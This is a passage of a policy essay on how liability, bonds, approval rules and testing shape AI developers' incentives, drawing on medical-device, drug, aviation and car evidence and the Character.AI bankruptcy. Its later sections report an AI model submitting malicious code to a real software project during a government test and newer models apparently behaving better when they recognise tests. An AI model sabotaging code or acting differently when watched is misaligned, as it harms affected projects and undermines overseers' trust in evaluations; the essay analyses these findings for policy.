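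Cheap repair works well with making developers pay in full for harm. If a developer had to pay $1 million for each day that the first fault continued, it would repair the fault quickly and, rightly, not test for it. If it also had to pay the $1 billion for the second fault, it would test heavily for that one. The argument for cheap repair applies much more strongly against costs imposed on every release, because a repair is also a release.

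### The penalty on fixes

A respin has this defect too, because the chip designer pays for the repair but not for the harm a bug causes, and so often has good reason to leave a minor bug in. Chipmakers commonly sell processors with known bugs, publish a list of the bugs and let software makers work around them.

Suppose an AI developer finds a fault that will do $1 million of harm a day for the 100 days its model has left in service. The developer expects to pay a tenth of the total in damages, or $10 million, so a $1 million repair is worthwhile. If the government also charges the $40 million release fee from the earlier example, the repair costs $41 million. The developer then saves money by leaving the fault alone, and other people suffer $100 million of harm. Even a free compulsory review can add to the harm, because the faulty model does another $30 million of damage during a 30-day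 review unless the developer takes it out of service or returns to an older version.

Such a wait can last months for medical device software. The maker of a device approved under the strictest US procedure generally has to apply again to change it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. Most AI devices go through an easier procedure, 510(k), in which the maker shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The median review of such devices took 151 days in 2024 (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, 2025). If a fix had to wait that long, a fault doing $1 million of harm a day would do $151 million of harm in the meantime.

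The 151-day median overstates the delay for many repairs. It is a figure for whole devices, and 20 of the 159 devices cleared through the 510(k) procedure took a shorter version meant for a maker's changes to its own product. Under FDA guidance from 2017, makers also generally don't need a new submission for a software change that only strengthens security or only returns the device to its cleared specification. The delay therefore mainly affects repairs that also change how a device performs. Retraining an AI model usually does that, because it can affect answers unrelated to the fault.

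### Repairs agreed in advance

In December 2022 Congress gave device makers a way to avoid repeated applications, called a predetermined change control plan. The maker describes future changes when it first applies to sell the device, and the FDA reviews the plan along with the device. The maker can then make those changes without applying again, as long as the device stays safe and effective. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends that a plan for AI software contain:

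- a detailed description of each planned modification
- a protocol for developing, validating and introducing the modifications, which covers data, retraining, performance tests and update procedures
- an assessment of their benefits and risks, and of how the maker will reduce the risks

The maker of Fibresolve, software that helps doctors diagnose a lung-scarring disease, has already used such a plan to update its diagnostic model without a new submission or a wait for the FDA. The new version still had to meet the same targets as the original for detecting the disease and for ruling it out. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* explains that the maker made sure no patient's data appeared in both the training and test sets, and checked that the new version did no worse than the old one for particular groups of patients.

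Few makers use these plans. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that a team led by Patryk Dabek of Washington University in St. Louis found authorised plans for only 43 of 794 AI devices from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%. Almarie and colleagues found plans for 28 of 168 devices in 2024, or 16.7%. The two teams probably counted differently, because otherwise the other 626 devices in Dabek's study would have had only 15 plans between them.

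Dabek's team thought the process was generally accessible to makers with differing levels of experience, and could not identify what was holding them back. Part of the reason may be the work involved, which a maker has to do before it knows which changes it will need. Lawyers at a 2025 conference warned companies not to underestimate how long a plan takes to write, according to *Experts offer advice on preparing PCCPs* (Eglovitch, 2025). Still, *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from an American surgeons' society, warns that without well-designed plans, regulation could delay improvements to AI surgical tools.

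A plan for pre-agreed changes can cover faults that nobody foresaw, because it can describe the type of repair without naming the fault. For a frontier model, an authority could agree beforehand that the developer may restore an earlier approved version, add a stricter filter or retrain the model on newly discovered failures, and could set tests that the repaired model must pass. Restoring an approved version is the easiest case, because the authority has already examined it. Retraining is harder, because a general-purpose model has no short list of targets like Fibresolve's.

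The EU AI Act already has a provision of this sort. A substantial modification to a high-risk system doesn't trigger a new conformity assessment if the provider defined the change in advance and documented it in the initial assessment. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act doesn't specify how detailed that definition must be. A developer could present almost any upgrade as a planned repair if the definition can be vague, but few repairs will qualify if it must be very precise.

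Companies that build products on another company's model also can't list in advance the changes that company will make to it. The FDA raises this problem in its 2026 paper. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the agency is considering options for updates ranging from records the maker keeps internally to FDA authorisation before each change. Pre-agreed plans are one of the options.

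### Fixed costs and the charge of regulatory capture

Rules can also be expensive for companies whose models are sound. If compliance costs $10 million a year, it takes 20% of revenue at a company that earns $50 million and 0.1% at one that earns $10 billion. Some small companies would close or never start, leaving customers with fewer suppliers. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, credits competition with driving progress and helping prevent a concentration of power.

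David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, made this objection to the plan that Amodei published the same day, which includes compulsory risk assessments and audits. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies shape their own regulation to their advantage. He described the requirements as "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", especially labs that sell a single family of models, and said the requirements would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. A large developer can spread the cost of assessing one model across millions of customers, while a small firm that builds 100 custom models might have to pay for 100 assessments.

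Sacks does not object to every cost this way. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he still prefers product liability to an approval regime. That position is consistent, because damages depend on the harm a company does, while an audit can cost a careful small company as much as a careless large one. But liability also has fixed costs, including lawyers and insurance.

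Dean Ball also worries that tort suits could bring software's growth to a halt. In an essay in Hyperdimensional, he argues that American innovation has tended to happen where the law limits liability, as with Covid vaccines, rocket launches, internet platforms and above all software. But his examples don't all support freeing companies from cost, since launch companies have to buy insurance for harm to third parties. Ball also doubts that AI developers should keep software's protection from liability for much longer.

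Some people who support regulation also distrust the large developers. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, Noah (2026) accepts that AI needs some regulation but doesn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

A size threshold answers much of the objection about small firms. Anthropic's June framework uses thresholds for training compute, revenue and research spending to cover only the largest developers. If Congress kept those thresholds in the November plan, a startup with 100 custom models would pay nothing, and the companies asking for the rules would bear almost all the direct cost. A waiting period that applied only to them would also give smaller rivals time to catch up. The large developers could still gain from regulatory capture in other ways. For example, they could supply most of the experts who write the tests, or they could benefit when a growing rival crossed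 the threshold and immediately faced the full burden.

The threshold also leaves out smaller models. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long warned about these, especially the ones people can download and customise until few safeguards remain. A lower threshold would cover more of these models but also more small companies. A threshold based on what a model can do would match the danger better, but small companies would then have to pay for tests to find out whether the rules applied to them.

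### Staged release

By releasing a model in stages, a developer can limit the harm from faults and still learn much of what it would from a full release. Suppose a fault would do $1 million of harm a day if everyone had the model. If only 1% of users have it for the first ten days, and harm is proportional to use, the fault does about $100,000 of harm instead of $10 million. A legal requirement could then apply when the developer wants to widen access, and the developer would remain free to repair the model within the current stage.

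OpenAI, the best-known advocate of learning through release, accepts limits of this kind. In its 2025 post, the company says the risks of some future models may be unacceptable even relative to their benefits. In that case, it may release a model only to trusted users or in constrained settings, or release tools that the AI has developed instead of the AI itself. In November 2026, its leaders went further and called for shared limits on AI capability. VandeHei and Allen report that developers would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each new capability threshold.

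Small release stages are unlikely to reveal rare faults. Suppose a fault occurs once in 10 million conversations. A trial with a million conversations has only about a 10% chance of revealing it, but a full release with 100 million conversations a day would produce it about ten times a day. The developer can find and repair the fault after full release if each occurrence does modest harm, but if a single occurrence could cause a catastrophe, the developer has to find it through testing before then or restrict what the model can do.

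## Whether developers would really bear the cost

Some people who want AI releases to stay cheap, including David Sacks, would still make developers pay for harm. Liability only gives a developer a reason to test if it expects victims to win in court and expects to have the money to pay them.

### When the award is larger than the firm

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000 who faces a judgment of $100,000. They treat it the same as a judgment of $30,000, because either would take everything they have.

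In the testing model from earlier sections, a $1 billion award that a developer expects to pay one time in ten, five years later, is equivalent to a cost of about $50 million today, and the developer spends $16 million on testing. If the developer can pay only $200 million, the equivalent cost falls to about $10 million. Testing doesn't pay for itself until a fault costs the developer about $22 million, so this developer does none, and the chance of a serious fault stays at 90%. It would need about $450 million in assets before testing became worthwhile.

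Low assets matter most when payment is also unlikely and late. If the same developer were certain to lose its $200 million immediately, it would spend $44 million on testing. For this developer, larger awards can't make up for a low chance of payment, because a $10 billion award would take the same $200 million as a $1 billion award. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, therefore separate firms that escape detection from firms that can't pay, two groups that economists had often treated as one.

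The developer will also release too many models. Its untested model is expected to cause $900 million of harm, of which the developer expects to pay $9 million, so it gains from releasing any such model that earns more than $9 million.

Shavell finds that the problem is milder under negligence, because a firm that takes reasonable care owes nothing. Suppose courts accept $30 million of testing as reasonable care. A developer with $800 million in assets would spend that much under negligence, but about $12 million under strict liability. A developer with $200 million would spend less than $30 million under either rule. This ranking may not hold for AI, because Shavell assumes that care takes effort rather than money. MacMinn's *On the Judgment Proof Problem* (2002) finds that strict liability produces more care when care costs money, as most AI testing does.

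### What Character.AI left for its claimants

Character.AI lets people talk to chatbots, often modelled on celebrities and fictional characters. Investors valued it at $1 billion in 2023. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, and other families later sued too. The company agreed to settle five cases in January 2026 and filed for bankruptcy on 12 October. It reported assets of $50 million to $100 million, according to Egypt Independent's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026), a reprinted CNN story. Its debts exceeded $50 million, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*.

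Character.AI might well have failed without any lawsuits. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes a court filing that lists high costs and "potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement" as causes of the bankruptcy. Computing alone cost $10 million a month in 2025, while revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month. By August 2026 the company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month.

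Much of the money connected with Character.AI had gone to others before anyone sued. In August 2024, Google reportedly paid about $2.7 billion to license the company's technology, buy out its investors and rehire its two founders. Garcia sued two months later.

The five families who settled received an unknown amount. ABC 17 News reported that the terms of the agreement in Garcia's case were not immediately available, and that Google and Character.AI's founders were also parties to it. Google could easily have paid the whole sum, so the settlements don't show that Character.AI bore much of the cost.

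Families with unsettled claims have worse prospects. Private lawsuits were still pending in December, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Bankruptcy normally pauses suits against the company, and people with injury claims share what remains after secured lenders and the costs of the case are paid. Smirks and Pangs Acquisition won the auction for the platform with an offer of over $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash. Disney will pay $20 million for a licence and some other assets, according to Character.ai's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026).

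The two sales would therefore raise about $45 million in cash. If the company owed $50 million to ordinary creditors and $100 million to injured users, all ranking equally, and had no other money, each creditor would get about 30 cents on the dollar. Legal fees and secured debts would reduce that, but liability insurance, leftover cash or further payments from Google could raise what families receive.

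The buyer wants to avoid liability for old claims. The company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) proposes selling its assets free and clear of all claims, as far as bankruptcy law allows. Rijo reports in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (2026) that the contract Smirks and Pangs signed in November, when its bid was $10 million, required a court finding that it was not liable for earlier user interactions. The bankruptcy court is due to consider the sales on 7 and 8 December. If it approves them on those terms, the chatbots will stay in service and the old claims will remain with the seller.

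The lawsuits did put some pressure on Character.AI, which added pop-ups directing users to mental health resources and, in late 2025, stopped under-18s from having back-and-forth conversations with its bots. Senators were also investigating the company that year, so the lawsuits may not be the only reason for the changes. Both changes came after children had used the product for years, which suggests that the threat of liability encouraged fixes after release more than testing before it.

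### Developers that can pay

Anthropic could easily pay a $1 billion award. It had raised $141 billion by October 2026 and still had $131 billion, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). A federal judge approved its $1.5 billion copyright settlement on 20 July, according to *Judge Approves Anthropic's $1.5B Settlement of Copyright Lawsuit* (Claims Journal, 2026). The settlement is about 1.1% of the $131 billion. Sellers reported that insurance did not pay for all of it, so Anthropic bore at least part of the cost. But a developer's wealth doesn't make payment more likely or faster. In the testing model, a developer with Anthropic's money still does only $16 million of testing.

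The authors in the copyright case had advantages that most injured people lack. American copyright law generally sets damages of at least $750 for each infringed work, so they didn't have to prove how much each copy had cost them. They could also sue as a group, and the settlement covered nearly half a million books. Their claim was about how Anthropic had obtained the books, so testing its models before release would not have prevented it.

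Even Anthropic could not pay the damages from a large enough disaster. The catastrophe in Weil's clinical-trial example would cause an average of $1 trillion in harm, more than seven times Anthropic's cash. Mowshowitz also puts the company's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. If a disaster bankrupted Anthropic, suppliers with unpaid contracts could compete with the victims for the same money.

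### How long injury suits take

The table shows three suits over different kinds of harm from AI.

| Suit | Filed | Main ruling before the outcome | Outcome | Time from filing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, over a teenager's death | October 2024 | Most claims could proceed, May 2025 | Settlement, January 2026 | 15 months |
| *Walters v. OpenAI*, over ChatGPT's false statements about a radio host | June 2023 | Case could proceed, January 2024 | Judgment for OpenAI, May 2025 | 23 months |
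| *Benavides v. Tesla*, over a fatal crash involving driver-assistance software | 2021 | Case could go to trial, June 2025 | Verdict of about $243 million against Tesla, August 2025 | About 4 years |

When a developer decides how much to test, the delay it faces is longer than the time from filing. Character.AI's platform had been open for more than three years when Garcia settled. The Tesla crash happened in 2019, six years before the verdict, and Tesla said it would appeal. The model's five-year delay is therefore plausible for a trial but probably too long for a settlement. With a three-year delay, a developer that could pay $1 billion would increase its spending on testing from $16 million to $22 million, while one that could pay $200 million would still spend nothing.

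Settlements pay victims sooner, but they leave the law unsettled. In Garcia's case, Judge Anne Conway was not prepared to rule that the chatbot's words were protected speech, according to the ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides*. This left the question open, as Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* notes. The parties settled before trial, so no appeal court answered it, and the next developer can raise the same defence.

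Confidential settlement terms also keep other developers from learning what a similar fault would cost them. A developer that hears only that a rival settled may guess that the payment was anywhere from $100,000 to $100 million. A parent suing Character.AI told the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025) that the company was fighting to keep the case out of public view.

### Tracing the harm to a developer

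Victims can't sue over harm they don't know about. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, but the government learned of it only in September, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor. A more serious breach could have done damage for three months before the government found out, and a small business that was breached might never have learned that an AI agent was involved.

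An agent may leave detailed logs, but the developer often holds them, which weakens Weil's argument that victims can usually trace AI harms to a particular system. In the testing model, if half the victims who would otherwise have won damages never learn what happened, the developer's spending on testing falls to about $2 million. Hiding an incident can then save the developer more than preventing it would. A duty to report incidents would help if, as with recalls, the law punished concealment heavily enough.

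Causation can be hard to prove even when everyone knows which model was involved. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that Setzer had been struggling with his mental health. In such a case, a developer can argue that something other than the chatbot caused the death. Nolan's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (2026) reports that OpenAI denies causing the death of Adam Raine, a teenager whose family sued it in 2025. The families in these cases may at least be able to obtain the saved conversations, which victims of AI-assisted fraud usually can't.

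### Whether managers feel the cost

A company may lose money years after a bad release without the people who approved it losing anything. By the time Character.AI filed for bankruptcy, both founders had returned to Google. Karandeep Anand, who joined as chief executive in 2025 to help improve the company's reputation on safety, had left for Disney a month before the filing. Garcia had named the founders as defendants, so they faced some personal risk, but it is not clear whether either paid anything.

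Suppose a manager has a one-in-five chance of leaving each year and ignores any cost that arrives after that. The manager has about a 33% chance of still being there in five years. An award made then that counts as $50 million for the company therefore counts as only $16 million for the manager, which is too little to justify any testing.

Managers' share ownership can correct some of this. If investors expect a large award, the share price may fall as soon as victims sue, and the managers lose money before the case ends. This works best at listed companies, where investors can reprice the shares every day.

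Control of the company can weaken the link again. Anthropic's prospectus describes a special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters but no economic rights. A company owned by Anthropic's founders holds that share. A separate trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial interest, elects most of the board. Investors who lost money on a careless release would therefore find it hard to replace the people in charge. But the founders' other shares would presumably lose value too. The structure also lets managers spend more on safety than investors would like.

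### Capital, bonds, parent companies and executives

Compulsory insurance is one remedy for developers that can't pay. Lawmakers could also require developers to hold more money, set money aside before release, or share liability with their owners and managers. The table applies three of these remedies to the developer with $200 million.

| Rule | What a fault costs the developer today | Testing |
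|---|---|---|
| Ordinary liability | $10 million | none |
| Minimum capital of $1 billion, kept until claims are paid | $50 million | $16 million |
| Liability shared with a parent that can pay $1 billion and controls testing | $50 million | $16 million |
| A $200 million bond, lost within a year after half of serious faults | $87 million | $27 million |

**Minimum capital** would shut out some firms that ought to operate. Shavell imagines a chemical plant that could cause millions of dollars in damage but has an expected cost of only $100,000. A rule that its owner must have $2 million would exclude owners who would gladly pay the $100,000. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, again finds that such rules can improve care but may exclude firms with few assets. For AI, the requirement should at least rise with the harm a model could do. The developer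 would also have to keep the money after release, because a company losing $9 million a month would spend $200 million in less than two years.

**A posted bond** deals with that problem because the developer hands the money to a third party before release and gets it back later if nothing goes wrong. In the example, the bond leads to more testing than the other rules because the developer is more likely to lose the money and loses it sooner. The bond needs a trigger that doesn't depend on a long lawsuit, such as an agency's finding that the model caused a defined kind of incident. If the agency made many mistakes, the bond would start to resemble a flat fee. The bond would also cost careful developers money even when they got it back. If it earns 5% a year and the developer could have earned 15% elsewhere, tying up $200 million costs the developer $20 million a year.

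Some evidence that financial guarantees work comes from the oil and gas industry. In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019), the economist Judson Boomhower studied what happened after Texas began requiring producers to post bonds or similar security. Small firms' environmental results improved substantially and their output fell, with most of the lost production moving to larger firms that had better records. An AI bond might have a similar effect, though a regulator can recognise an abandoned well much more easily than a poorly tested model.

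**Parent-company liability** would stop a rich company from putting risky releases into a subsidiary with few assets. Courts already let victims reach a company's owners in some cases, but usually only if the owners have abused the corporate form. Shavell argues that extending liability to another party reduces risk to the extent that the party has assets at stake and can control the firm's actions. A parent that runs the subsidiary's laboratory meets both conditions, unlike an investor with 2% of the shares. Smirks and Pangs is a vehicle formed in November 2026 and wholly owned by a venture fund, according to *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (Faisal, 2026). If Character.AI's chatbots harm someone under its ownership, the victim's chance of compensation may depend on whether a court will look beyond Smirks and Pangs to the fund.

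**Executive liability** could reach managers even after they leave the company. But a manager's savings would cover very little of a $1 billion loss, and companies commonly buy insurance for their directors and officers. According to Sellers, Anthropic's prospectus mentions the rising cost of this insurance. Prison is harder to pass on, and Shavell notes that it can deter people with too few assets for financial penalties to deter them, though it is expensive for society. It seems best suited to acts that a court can identify clearly, such as hiding a failed test. Punishing managers for every serious fault could drive away careful managers as well as careless ones. Holding back part of their pay for five years would be a milder way to make them care about later claims.

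### Evidence that would settle the question

The most useful evidence would be the share of serious AI faults that lead to payment, how long payment takes and who provides the money. In the testing model, a developer that could pay a $1 billion award after three years would have to expect to pay after 15% of serious faults to test as much as a chip designer facing a $100 million respin. A developer with only $200 million would have to expect to pay after 76% of them.

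Researchers could estimate the first of these numbers by comparing developers' internal incident records with victims' claims. A reporting duty would make those records available. To find out the amounts, researchers would need courts or legislatures to make developers disclose what they, their insurers and their business partners each pay in settlements. Character.AI's bankruptcy should eventually provide one such figure, when the court decides how much injured users receive.

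None of this would prove that developers respond to the cost. To show that, researchers would need to compare testing before and after a change in who pays, as Boomhower did with environmental results in Texas. If a state required bonds only from developers above a certain size, researchers could compare how testing changed at firms just above and just below the threshold.

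## Whether a higher cost yields better testing

A developer that has to pay for its faults may look harder for them, or it may just write longer safety reports and release later. Researchers have studied comparable changes in cost for makers of aircraft, medical devices, drugs and cars. Most counted accidents, patents or new products because they couldn't observe the testing itself.

### Light aircraft after 1994

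Until 1994, an American maker of small planes could be sued over any aircraft it had ever built, and thousands from the 1930s and 1940s were still flying. That year, Congress ended product liability for planes with fewer than 20 seats once they were more than 18 years old. *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2008) followed a sample of 20,000 planes from 1982 to 2003 to see what happened when people lost the right to sue.

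Accidents became about 11% less likely. The drop was almost the same for planes that turned 18 in later years, and it disappeared when the researchers reran the analysis as if the law had passed in 1987. Comparing only 17-year-old and 19-year-old planes gave a drop of about 15%, but it was not statistically significant. Marginal Revolution's *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013) gives the final published estimate as 13.6%.

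Manufacturers had designed and built these planes at least 18 years earlier, so only owners and pilots could respond to the change. Owners kept about 5% fewer planes in active use, and night flying fell by about two-thirds from a low base. The study therefore shows that users take more care when they can't sue the maker, but it doesn't show how liability affects manufacturers' care in testing new planes. Businesses that let AI agents into their live databases might also take more care if they couldn't sue the developer, but a stranger harmed by an agent usually couldn't have taken any precaution.

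### Lawsuits and lighter approval for medical devices

Liability can also fall on a company that has no part in the testing. In the 1980s, DuPont and other chemical firms sold materials for medical implants and warned implant makers that testing the devices was not the suppliers' job. When Vitek, the leading maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990, its patients sued DuPont. Suppliers then began to leave the whole implant market.

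*When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) compared implant patents with patents for other medical devices from 1985 to 1995, excluding the jaw and breast implants at the centre of the lawsuits. Implant patents fell by 36% relative to the others after 1990. American firms' implant patents also fell relative to those of foreign firms, which could more easily buy materials elsewhere, so a general loss of interest in implants probably doesn't explain the drop. Galasso and Luo estimated that the missing devices cost $4.1 billion or more a year. They did not measure any gain in safety. Suppliers that leave a market do no testing for it, and a law that made cloud companies pay for faults in the models they host could have a similar result.

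Lawsuits against device makers themselves seem to have done more good. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) studied 45 leading firms from 1995 to 2020, including 16 that faced large groups of lawsuits. During the lawsuits, which typically lasted about seven years, the defendants introduced new products about 40% more slowly in the affected categories. Their later products had fewer and less severe adverse events than earlier ones, and they appeared to put more resources into safety technology.

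This is probably the best evidence from any of these industries that a cost tied to faults improves later products, but it doesn't show that extra testing was the reason. A firm also learns from a lawsuit what went wrong, and a firm that has just sold an unusually bad product would probably do better next time anyway.

*Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) examines what happened when the FDA relaxed its rules for established types of device. Makers of devices that moved from the middle risk class to the lowest no longer needed clearance before sale, but they lost a legal defence that clearance had given them. Serious adverse events then fell, mainly at large firms, which can't escape a judgment through bankruptcy as easily as small ones. Rogers found no detectable effect on safety from a later round of changes, which came when makers had already lost that defence.

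Devices that moved from the highest class to the middle one usually kept their legal protection, and serious adverse events did not change significantly. In *Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"*, Fiedler described this group's adverse-event results in an earlier version of the study as mixed and somewhat noisy.

Rogers concludes that liability can partly replace approval once people understand how a product fails, but that relaxing approval before then can raise the risk. Frontier models look much more like products at that earlier stage, because developers replace them within months, often before users have found all the ways they fail.

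### Drug approval after 1962

In 1962, Congress required drug companies to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe. It also ended a rule that let a drug go on sale if the FDA had not rejected it within 60 days. Companies had to do much more testing. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, cite an estimate that the cost of developing a new drug rose from $1.2 million in 1962 to $11.5 million in 1972. In the 1950s about a third of the drugs that entered clinical trials reached the market, compared with fewer than a tenth later.

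The economist Sam Peltzman counted an average of 43 new drugs a year in the decade before the law and 16 in the decade after it, according to Econlib. He concluded that the law cost consumers about as much as a 5% to 10% tax on prescriptions, the Becker Friedman Institute reports. For this estimate, he predicted the number of new drugs from earlier demand and attributed the entire shortfall to the law. But doctors and drug companies had also become more cautious after thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects, and researchers may have run short of easy discoveries.

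Grabowski and colleagues compared the United States with Britain to try to separate these causes. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs discovered per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. The American law would then account for the difference, roughly a halving. The comparison is rough because it has only two years of British data from before 1962 and Britain tightened its own rules in 1963. Beckman, who interviewed executives at eight drug companies, found that the law had no visible effect on an already falling trend between 1963 and 1967.

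The extra testing seems to have done little to raise the share of new drugs that worked. In expert ratings that Peltzman collected, fewer than 10% of new drugs were ineffective both before and after the law. That share was too low to fall much further, and the ratings leave out any dangerous drugs that the new trials kept off the market. Even so, of the historical cases, this one best supports the view that approval mostly causes delay.

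### Car recalls and later defects

Car recalls were followed by modest improvements. Kalaignanam, Kushwaha and Eilert, in *The Impact of Product Recalls on Future Product Reliability and Future Accidents*, studied 27 car makes from 1995 to 2011. When a make recalled more vehicles, buyers reported fewer problems with its new cars the following year. A year after that, there were fewer injuries from faults in the make's vehicles and fewer recalls. The problem reports covered all of a make's new models, including those it had not recalled, which suggests the company had learned lessons that applied beyond the recalled models.

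The effect was small. An increase in recalls equal to a full year's sales preceded a fall of about 0.9 injuries per million cars sold, compared with an average of about 70 injuries per million. Some of the fall may be a return to normal after a bad year. Brands with a better reputation improved less, perhaps because they could treat a recall as a fluke.

*Do vehicle recalls reduce the number of accidents?* estimates that a 10% increase in a model's recall rate cuts that model's accidents by between 0.78% and 1.6%. Much of that benefit presumably comes from repairing the recalled cars, so it is weaker evidence that recalls improve later testing. *The Role of Volition in Organizational Learning* (Haunschild and Rhee, 2004) found that carmakers learned from recalls they started themselves rather than from those a regulator ordered. If AI developers are similar, they may learn less from a forced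 suspension than its cost would lead one to expect. *Learning from Conformance Quality Failures That Triggered Product Recalls* calls earlier findings on the subject mixed.

### Testing without a complete specification

These industries could at least define a serious failure. A chip team works from a written specification, which is more precise. If the specification requires a circuit to multiply two numbers, every test has one right answer, and formal verification can cover every possible input. Even so, only 5% of fixed-circuit projects in the 2026 survey avoided a respin.

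A general-purpose AI model has no complete specification. Its developer can write some exact rules, such as never to show one user another user's files, but can't list the right response to every request for advice or every step an agent should take in an unfamiliar computer system. Testers therefore pick examples and judge the results. If a model passes 3,000 tests without a failure, they can be 95% confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 requests of the kind they sampled, but they have learned very little about other kinds of requests.

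A high score can hide frequent failures. Google researchers built *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, November 2026) from 544 questions that people find easy. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When the researchers required consistent answers across repeated tries and close variants of a question, the average fell to 86%. A model that is right 97% of the time has about an 86% chance of answering correctly on five independent tries. At that rate, a business that runs a task 1,000 times a day would see about 30 failures a day.

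The researchers chose questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so the exam probably overstates how often models fail at easy tasks in general. Nearly three-quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading images. But a developer would prefer to use the single-try score in a contract or an approval rule, and that score poorly predicts how often customers will encounter a failure.

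### What METR found in October 2026

Tests for dangerous behaviour are less mature than tests of ability. Anthropic argued in its *Risk Report* (August 2026) that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that claim for the nonprofit METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

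The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose. The review was fairly light, since they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. A developer in this position could pass an approval process honestly and still have little protection once its next model is more capable.

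Models that recognise tests make the results harder to interpret. Anthropic's report lists as a limitation that models may do this more often than Anthropic believes. The UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, gives an example in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). During one of its tests in July, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project. When the institute replayed the scenario with newer Claude models, they attacked less often but also said more often that they were in a test. The newer models may be safer, or they may behave better when they suspect a test. Recognising tests can't explain all of the bad behaviour, though, because telling Mythos 5 that its target was a real person did not make it attack less.

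### Proofs for 123 software libraries

AI has greatly reduced the labour needed for very strong verification of some ordinary software. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries (collections of code that other programs reuse). Claude sometimes had to fix bugs before the proofs would work. Proofs of this kind used to take years of expert labour. The proof for seL4, the core of a small operating system, took 20 person-years.

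Each proof covers only a specific claim. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a proof that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. The proof does not cover larger inputs, programs that do several things at once, or wrong answers that the library returns without crashing.

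The proofs also cover only the libraries, not Claude. "No memory error" has a precise meaning in any program, but nobody has defined sound medical advice as precisely. AI progress may widen this difference. METR (2026) reports that agents inside AI companies do their best work where progress is easy to verify, such as finding vulnerabilities or rewriting existing software.

Developers could still make AI releases safer by proving properties of the software around a model. For example, "The agent cannot write to any file outside this folder" is a short specification, and a proof of it could cover every action the agent might try. A penalty for escapes from restricted environments could therefore lead developers to prove that such restrictions hold, even if nobody can prove that the agent won't try to escape.

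### Training to the test

A penalty for failing a fixed test encourages the developer to pass that test, which may not make the AI model safer. Suppose, in the testing model from earlier sections, that a published test covers half of the serious faults. Each half then starts with a 45% chance of a fault, and the developer can test for each separately, with k at $10 million. A $100 million penalty for any fault still leads the developer to spend $30 million on testing.

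| What the developer pays for | Testing | Chance of a fault that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Any serious fault, $100 million | $30 million | 20% |
| Failing the published test, $100 million | $15 million | 55% |
| Failing the published test, $200 million | $22 million | 50% |
| Failing a hidden test that finds half of all faults, $100 million | $16 million | 40% |
| Failing the published test, $100 million, plus $1 billion in damages for other faults, paid one time in ten, five years later | $23 million | 30% |

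Doubling the penalty for failing the published test lowers the chance of a fault by only five percentage points. No penalty on that test could bring the chance below 45%, because the developer ignores the other half of the faults.

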